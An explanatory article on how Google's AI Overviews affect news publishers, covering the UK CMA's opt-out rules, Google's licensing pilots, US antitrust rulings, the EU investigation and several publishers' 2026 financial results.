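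Publishers had asked for separate settings for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A publisher might feel obliged to stay in overviews, because they are prominent on the results page, but prefer to leave AI Mode. Google replied that the two increasingly work as one product. The CMA decided against separate settings, partly because too many choices could make the control harder to use.

Many publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian's owner, wanted to go further and make Google use a separate crawler for AI, which they could block themselves without relying on a Google setting. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA thought a separate crawler would work about as well as a good control but cost much more, since even a small extra cost per site adds up across the web. It also pointed out that Google could still move pages from search to AI inside its own systems, so someone would have to check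 on Google either way. Tobitt writes that the CMA told Google to separate its crawlers, but the CMA rejected that option.

Some publishers, including DMG Media, argued that they had let Google copy their pages so it could link to them, and that Google should have to ask permission before using the pages for AI, rather than publishers having to opt out. Google said some of the rules could put it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The CMA kept the opt-out and left copyright to the British government, which is working on its own policy.

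The protection has gaps. Google doesn't have to remove what its models learned from a site before the site opted out. It can't pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can use the same articles if they appear in an open dataset. The CMA reasoned that anyone may use such datasets. Publishers objected that the legality of some of them is disputed.

The rules cover answers shown to people in Britain, wherever the publisher is. The CMA added a provision meant to stop Google from retaliating against sites that opt out in Britain, for example by lowering their rankings in other countries. Google voluntarily extended the opt-out control to the rest of the world, so an American newspaper can use it for answers shown to Americans, but the British rules don't require Google to keep offering it there.

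### Why leaving alone rarely pays

The CMA hasn't ordered Google to pay publishers. It expects them to negotiate better deals now that they can refuse, and says it will work on further measures if they can't. However, a publisher's threat to opt out is only convincing if it could withstand the consequences. Google warns on its help page that after a site opts out, content from other sites will still be available in the AI features and may look similar.

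Suppose Google shows an overview on 1,000 searches. The overview cites a site that also has an ordinary link on the page. The figures in the table's first row are invented.

| What happens | Clicks on the ordinary link | Clicks on the citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site stays in | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| The site leaves alone, and Google uses its rivals | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| So many sites leave that Google shows no overview | 33 | 0 | 33 |

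The 33 comes from the browser experiment, in which overviews cut organic clicks by 39.8%:

33 × (1 − 0.398) ≈ 20

All of the sites would do better if enough of them left, but a site that goes first loses 5 clicks and gains none.

The loss would be smaller if some people who would have clicked the citation used the ordinary link instead. A publisher that opted out alone would gain clicks overall if the overview became so much worse without its article that clicks on the ordinary link rose from 20 to more than 25. This is most likely when the publisher has something nobody else has, such as its own product tests. It's less likely for a scoop, because other sites often repeat the main facts within hours and Google can cite those sites instead.

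A very large group of publishers would probably have to opt out to make overviews disappear. Overviews typically cite several sources, often from beyond the first page of ordinary results, so Google has plenty of replacements. Even if every newspaper left, Google could still use Wikipedia, YouTube and Facebook. Newspapers are hardest to replace on breaking news, but Google rarely shows overviews for it. Competing publishers that agreed to leave together might also face antitrust action.

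German outlets lost visits after staying out of Google News extracts, a discouraging precedent. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that the European Union's copyright directive gave publishers a right to refuse Google or demand a fee, but that Google's stronger bargaining position undermined that right. They wanted mandatory licensing instead.

The CMA acknowledged publishers' concerns but expects the control to strengthen their position. Its best argument is that a site with a few irreplaceable sections could withdraw only those, which would give Google a reason to offer something for them. This could help a publisher with unusual archives or data, but it won't do much for one whose articles resemble everyone else's.

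Google began showing Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews while the opt-out was still rolling out, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. News sites that opt out might lose that placement too.

Few sites have publicly described what happened when they opted out. Shepard, who writes a newsletter on search marketing, tried it with his own site and concluded in November that Google's AI citations were "significantly more important than we thought" and that opting out would probably reduce a site's traffic. In one search he shows, opting out would have removed three of his site's four links, because those three were in the AI answer. His result fits the reasoning above, but it comes from one marketing site, and a newspaper that many people search for by name might lose less.

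Better evidence may come in 2027. Google has to give the CMA data on how many publishers use each control, and the CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary of its reports. A large publisher could also test the effect of opting out by doing so for a random half of its site's sections and comparing their total clicks from Google with the other half's.

### What Google pays

About 400 publishers take part in Google's News AI pilot, a licensing program, according to a Google figure that Abu-Fadel reports. They include The Washington Post, CNN, the Financial Times and Axios, a prominent critic of Google's AI search. The number of publishers doesn't indicate how much Google pays, since 400 small payments could total less than one of OpenAI's large deals with news companies.

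Google is also testing payments for individual contributions to its AI answers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that the company has approached at least dozens of publishers, many of them outside the news business, for what it calls the "AI contribution pilot". Google pays when it judges that a publisher's content "significantly" contributed to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Publishers can leave the program at any time. The pilot has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones, perhaps because large ones hope to negotiate a fixed sum.

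Publishers that join see a monthly earnings figure in Search Console but no detailed explanation of how Google calculated it. One person described the program to Digiday as "quite black box". If an overview cites eight pages, Google might decide that only two contributed significantly, and the publishers of the other six would have no way to challenge that.

There is a reasonable case for paying by value. If Google paid for every citation, some sites would mass-produce pages to collect the money, and a published formula would help them. Google told Digiday that the pilot is an early test of how to reward high-quality content, on top of the traffic it already sends. But Google could guard against abuse and still tell each publisher which articles earned money.

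A publisher also needs to know whether the payment covers its losses. Suppose a site loses 5,000 visits a month to AI answers, each visit is worth 2 cents, and Google pays the site $60 a month. The site loses $100 in revenue, so it is $40 worse off. But it can't calculate the lost revenue unless it knows how many people would have clicked without the AI answers.

Critics told Digiday that the program looks more like a "legal fig leaf" than a meaningful payout. Even small payments could help Google with regulators. The CMA plans to use deals between Google and publishers as one sign of whether its rules are working, so it will need to consider the amounts paid as well as the number of deals.

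In a June 2026 policy paper on AI regulation in the United States, Google wrote that it was "exploring new types of partnership and value-exchange models", according to Brooker (2026). The article's headline, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, goes further than the quotation, since a company can explore a payment model without accepting that it owes anyone money.

The paper also distinguishes between using publishers' work to train models and using it to keep answers fresh and accurate. Google maintains that training on public web pages is legal, though it thinks AI companies should let sites refuse. Its experiments with payment concern the second use. A newspaper with new reporting every day therefore has much more to sell than a site whose main asset is an archive that Google's models have already learned from.

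### The newspapers' lawsuit

American publishers have tried to change Google's terms through antitrust law. On March 20, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington dismissed a suit by two small newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle of Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers, PPC Land reports. They had sought to represent other publishers in a class action. Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally monopolized general search.

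The newspapers accused Google of tying, which is when a company with power over one product makes its customers take another. They alleged that Google let publishers appear in search results only if they also supplied articles for its AI.

Mehta objected mainly that the publishers weren't buying a second product. They were supplying content in return for a place in search. According to Press Gazette, he wrote that "coercive or not, this is simply not a tying arrangement," at least as courts have understood the term. A tying claim also requires two separate products, and he agreed with Google that search and AI Overviews are not separate. He suggested that Gemini would have been a more suitable second product, but that the claim would still have been implausible.

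The judge dismissed the newspapers' tying claims even though he had earlier ruled against Google. He found that the newspapers were not in the market for general search services, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026). Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to show harm in the market where competition suffered, and these newspapers neither run nor compete with a search engine.

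The newspapers also relied on market shares for online news, which Mehta considered unreliable. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out News Publishers' Monopoly Claims Against Google* reports that the figures counted a visit to YouTube to watch an old music video as news, but left out readers who used the New York Times or CNN apps. Better data might fix that problem, but it wouldn't fix the tying claim.

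Mehta's words "coercive or not" left open whether Google treats publishers fairly. The CMA could act on much the same complaint without proving that Google tied two products together, because British law lets it require fair dealing from a company with strategic market status.

### Penske and Chegg

Penske Media sued Google in 2025. It alleged that Google forces publishers to allow AI Overviews of their content if they want to stay in search, according to LexisNexis' *Google defends AI search summaries in Rolling Stone publisher's lawsuit*. Google called the suit "legally defective in every way". Columbia Journalism Review noted that Penske chose antitrust over copyright soon after AI companies won two copyright cases over training. Penske argued that overviews compete unfairly with its sites because people who have read a summary are less likely to click. Chegg, an online education company,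 filed its own suit over the effect of AI Overviews on its traffic.

After the newspapers lost, Chegg and Penske Media asked for oral argument. They said their claims differed from the newspapers' in ways that would change the outcome, according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). Mehta denied the request as "unnecessary" in early May, but said he would schedule a hearing if he needed one.

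By late October he had dismissed their antitrust claims as well, Abu-Fadel reports. The article doesn't give his reasons. He may have followed the reasoning of his March ruling, since Penske, like the newspapers, objected to trading content for a place in search. But the two companies had argued that their differences from the newspapers should decide the outcome, so the March ruling may not explain why they lost. It's unclear whether any of the plaintiffs in the three cases has appealed.

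Google's worldwide opt-out would make a new lawsuit of this kind harder to win. A publisher can no longer argue it must accept AI Overviews to stay in search, though it could still seek damages for the period before it had the choice. The opt-out doesn't settle whether search and AI Overviews are separate products, because courts generally look at whether customers want two products separately, and an opt-out for publishers is weak evidence of what searchers want.

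### The European Commission's case

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into how Google uses online content for AI. The case was still open in late May 2026, when the CMA consulted the Commission's announcement for its own decision. The CMA said it would take account of developments in the case. European regulators were also looking at opt-outs by April, according to The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026).

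EU law also prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair trading conditions, so the complaint doesn't have to meet the American definition of tying. Google can now answer that any European publisher may refuse AI Overviews and keep its place in search. Publishers can reply that the right to refuse is of little use if they lose clicks by using it, and that Google should pay those who stay in AI Overviews.

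## What publishers' financial results show

Google's payments to publishers are mostly secret, but publicly traded publishers report their income every quarter. The table shows four publishers' results for the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The New York Times' traffic figure is for October.

| Company | Traffic | Total revenue | Advertising, subscriptions or licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
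| The New York Times | Visits up 11% | Up 9.7% | Digital subscription revenue up 14.6% |
| People Inc. | Visits to main sites down 26% | Down 5% | Digital advertising down 8%, licensing up 49% |
| Ziff Davis | Google referrals down 37% | Down 5.6% | Advertising and performance marketing down 7.7% |
| USA Today Co. | Monthly visitors down 14% | Down 7.4% | Indirect digital advertising down 32% |

### People Inc. and its licensing income

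People Inc., which publishes People, Allrecipes and Investopedia, has been unusually open about its traffic losses. Its visits from Google search fell 70% in two years, according to 久遠 (2026) in the Japanese trade publication Media Innovation (*People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に*). Google search's share of the company's traffic had dropped from 54% to 24% by the third quarter of 2025, Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* reports. By the second quarter of 2026, it was 21%.

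People Inc. is also losing visits from sources other than Google search. In that second quarter, visits to its 19 main sites fell 22% from a year earlier and visits from Google search fell 40%, according to VideoWeek (2026). If Google supplied 21% of the remaining visits, the company lost about 11 visits from Google and 11 from other sources for every 100 it had a year earlier.

AI Overviews probably don't explain all of People Inc.'s lost Google traffic either. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) cites a company presentation that put the "penetration" of AI Overviews at 82%, while 久遠 says they appear on 90% of searches related to the company's content. Both figures are far higher than the rates for news. In Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment, an overview removed 39.8% of organic clicks. At that rate, even if the share of these searches with an overview had risen from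 zero to 90% in two years, the predicted loss would be 36%, about half of what People Inc. reported. Searches for recipes and health advice may lose more clicks than average, though, and chatbots have presumably taken some readers.

Digital revenue still rose 2%, to $288.5 million. Licensing, which includes payments from Apple News and AI companies, grew 49% to $52.7 million, which implies about $35.4 million a year earlier. Excluding licensing, digital revenue fell about 5%, from $248 million to $236 million.

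People Inc. has replaced its lost digital income for now, but it needed a large rise in licensing revenue to do so. Licensing depends on a few big customers, who may pay less when their contracts come up for renewal. The company also says that 43% of its digital revenue no longer depends on visits, but that share would rise even without new sales because advertising on its own sites is shrinking.

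Digital ad revenue has fallen much less than traffic. It fell 3% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 8% in the following year, or about 11% over two years, while Google visits fell 70%. One reason is that ad rates have gone up "significantly", as the company's finance chief told investors, according to Digiday. Tobitt reports that in the second quarter of 2026, revenue tied to visits fell only 1% while visits fell 22%. That means the company earned about 27% more per visit.

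Other publishers seem to have benefited from the same strong ad market. *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that display advertising was the biggest growth area among publishers surveyed by the trade body AOP, even though their digital revenue fell. Advertisers may be paying more because publishers have less ad space to sell, or because the low-value visits disappeared first. If rates rose mainly because advertisers had bigger budgets, a recession could expose how much traffic publishers have lost.

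People Inc.'s digital adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and certain other costs, fell 2% to $72 million. That is a little disappointing, since licensing an article costs very little once someone has written it. The measure also leaves out restructuring costs, and the company is cutting 195 jobs.

People Inc.'s total revenue fell by about $20 million because print revenue fell by $25 million. Print magazines were declining long before AI Overviews, so the digital figures are a better measure of Google's effect on the company.

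### The New York Times

The Times has the best results of the four. Its revenue reached $768.5 million, according to Press.pl's *"The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów*. *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) reports that the company added 420,000 digital subscribers in three months. Digital subscriptions brought in $421.3 million. Average revenue per subscriber rose only 1.4%, to $9.93, according to *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026). Subscription revenue therefore grew almost entirely because the Times had more subscribers, about 13% more than a year earlier.

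The New York Times has 13.76 million subscribers and wants 15 million by the end of 2027 (Owen, 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). To get there, it needs to add about 250,000 each quarter, well below its current pace. But its shares fell 7.5% in August after it warned that subscription revenue growth would slow (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Down 7.5% After Warning Subscription Revenue Will Slow*).

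The Times may not have had much lost traffic to make up for. *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that visits to its site rose 11% in October 2026, when only 10 of the 50 biggest English-language news sites grew. The Times's revenue growth shows that a subscription business can thrive while search traffic declines across the industry, but not that subscriptions can rescue a publisher that has already lost its search readers.

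### Ziff Davis, USA Today Co. and Future

Ziff Davis lost 37% of its Google referrals after losing 23% the year before, leaving it with about half of what it had two years ago. Chief executive Vivek Shah told analysts, "We're not planning on a search recovery," according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026).

Ziff Davis's revenue from advertising and performance marketing, in which an advertiser pays for results such as sales, fell 7.7% to $186 million. Search was one cause. Another was the company's health business, which shrank 9.5% because MedPage Today, its news site for doctors, lost share to competitors. Ziff Davis also lacks the licensing growth that helped People Inc. Shah said the company would consider licensing deals but wants to see how its copyright case against OpenAI develops. Ziff Davis is putting more effort into video, apps and email, and it will have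 cut its headcount by 10% by the end of the year.

USA Today Co. is the clearest example of a publisher whose advertising depends on search. Its indirect digital advertising, which it sells through automated markets and recommendation links, fell 32% to about $100 million a year. The company blamed fewer search referrals, the loss of an advertising partner, and a Google rule against "back button hijacking", in which a site interferes with readers who try to return to the previous page. Rijo doesn't say how much of the decline each caused.

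That loss comes to about $12 million a quarter, while the company's total revenue fell by about $41 million. Even if search caused all of the decline in indirect advertising, it would account for less than a third of the fall in revenue. Adjusted EBITDA fell 36%, and the company described a program to cut costs by $100 million a year. Those cuts may improve profits in 2027 even if readers don't return.

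The British audience of Future's technology review site Tom's Guide is down 55% from before AI Overviews launched, and the company announced more redundancies in October, according to *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026). This comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI Overviews from other changes since the launch, such as those in Google's rankings. But the drop is consistent with the losses at Ziff Davis, whose best-known sites also review products.

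### What the growing companies have in common

A well-known name doesn't seem to be enough. USA Today Co. still reaches 161 million people a month, but chief executive Mike Reed said that advertisers pay less per thousand ad views for its search visitors than for any of its other users. The Times and People Inc. both have large sources of income that don't automatically shrink when a casual reader stays on Google. The Times has subscriptions, and People Inc. has licensing, events and social media campaigns.

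Licensing helps, but a publisher can grow without relying on it. The Times increased its operating profit by 16.4% in the quarter, even after spending $3.8 million on generative AI litigation. Commerce income looks like a weaker defense because it depends on people who search before they buy, and an AI summary can give them a recommendation. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on only four companies, and the Times was already far ahead on subscriptions before AI Overviews existed.

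A group's overall results can also hide falling profit at its newspapers. News Corp's revenue rose 6% and its net income 43% in the quarter to September, but profit at its News Media division fell 40% to $18 million. Growth may soon slow at the stronger companies too. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos* reports that the Times, People Inc., Reuters and News Corp all expect this because of lower traffic and more demanding advertisers.

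Private companies disclose much less. Axios's chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, told a Digiday conference that the company had reached its 2026 revenue goal in September. She wouldn't give the amount but said revenue had grown by between 10% and 50% compared with 2025, Peterson reports. That range covers anything from a good year to an exceptional one, and nobody outside the company knows how ambitious the goal was.

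Axios's growth is still encouraging because the company had complained loudly about losing Google readers. But it started as a newsletter company, so it may never have earned much from those readers. Axios Direct, its news feed for businesses, had only just gone on sale, so it can't have contributed much to the result.

Private companies also choose which results to announce, and are unlikely to say at a conference that they missed a goal. Small sites that closed after losing their search traffic don't report anything. Publishers that report results are therefore probably doing better than publishers as a whole.

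### How many subscribers would replace the lost visits?

Lost search revenue can be hard to replace with subscriptions. A hypothetical site that gets 1 million search visits a month and earns $20 per thousand visits makes $20,000 a month from search. If it loses 40% of those visits, it loses $8,000 a month. It would need 1,600 lasting subscribers paying $5 a month to make up the difference, before costs.

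The answer changes a lot with the value of a visit:

| Assumption | Monthly loss | Subscribers needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 per thousand visits | $8,000 | 1,600 |
| $10 per thousand visits | $4,000 | 800 |
| $40 per thousand visits | $16,000 | 3,200 |
| $20 before the loss, $25 afterwards | $5,000 | 1,000 |
| $20 per thousand visits, but each subscription costs $1 a month to run | $8,000 | 2,000 |

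The fourth row resembles what happened at People Inc., where higher ad rates made up for some of the missing visits. To make up for all of them, the site's rate would have to rise from $20 to more than $33.

Sites that review products could face a much bigger gap. Shah said that Ziff Davis content appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, close to ten times the company's clicks from Google search. If both figures cover the third quarter, Ziff Davis got about 270 million clicks, about 160 million fewer than a year earlier. Its advertising and performance marketing revenue fell by about $15.5 million, or roughly 10 cents for each lost click. This estimate is very rough because the company also lost income for other reasons. At 10 cents a visit, the hypothetical site would lose $40,000 a month and need 8,000 subscribers to replace it.

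Cancellations matter at least as much as the ad rate. To keep 1,600 subscribers, the site needs 80 new ones a month if 5% cancel each month, or 48 if 3% do.

Some of those new subscribers could come from search, which still brings the site 600,000 visits a month, or 7.2 million a year. If the average searcher visits three times a year, that is 2.4 million people. At the earlier estimate of 28 subscribers per 100,000 visitors, about 670 of them would subscribe each year, or 56 a month.

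If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the site would stop growing at about 1,120 subscribers, when 56 people would leave and 56 would join every month. Subscriptions from search readers alone would never replace the lost income. If 3% cancel, the site could eventually pass 1,600 subscribers, but starting from zero, that would take more than five years.
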